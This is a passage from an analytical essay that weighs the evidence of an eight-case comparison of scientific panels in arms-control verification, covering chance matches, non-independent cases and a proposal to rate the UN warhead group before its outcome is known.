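Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. For example, nobody can observe what would have happened to the 1958 network if the experts had tested it first and changed nothing else.

Coincidence is also a serious possibility. Five of the eight bodies served a verification system that came into operation. A condition with no real effect, if it happened to be present in five cases, would match those five exactly with a probability of 1 in 56. With six such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would match is

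1 − (55/56)^6 ≈ 10 per cent

A looser match, like the one for public correction, is even more likely. The calculation also makes the table look like stronger evidence than it is, because it assumes that someone rated the cases without knowing how they ended, but the conditions come partly from the same histories they are supposed to explain.

The cases are not independent either. The designers of later bodies often copied earlier bodies, as VERTIC did when it used the seismologists as its model for warhead verification, so a feature may recur because it was familiar, whether or not it helped. The cases also leave out agreements that worked without an international panel of scientists. The parties to the 1963 test ban relied on their own instruments, and American and Russian inspectors could count missiles without first settling a scientific dispute.

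A fairer test would be to rate a body before anyone knows how it turns out. Researchers could do this with the UN's warhead group, which is not due to meet until January 2027. They could record now which of the six conditions it meets and what they expect to happen, then compare their predictions with the outcome after its last session in 2029.
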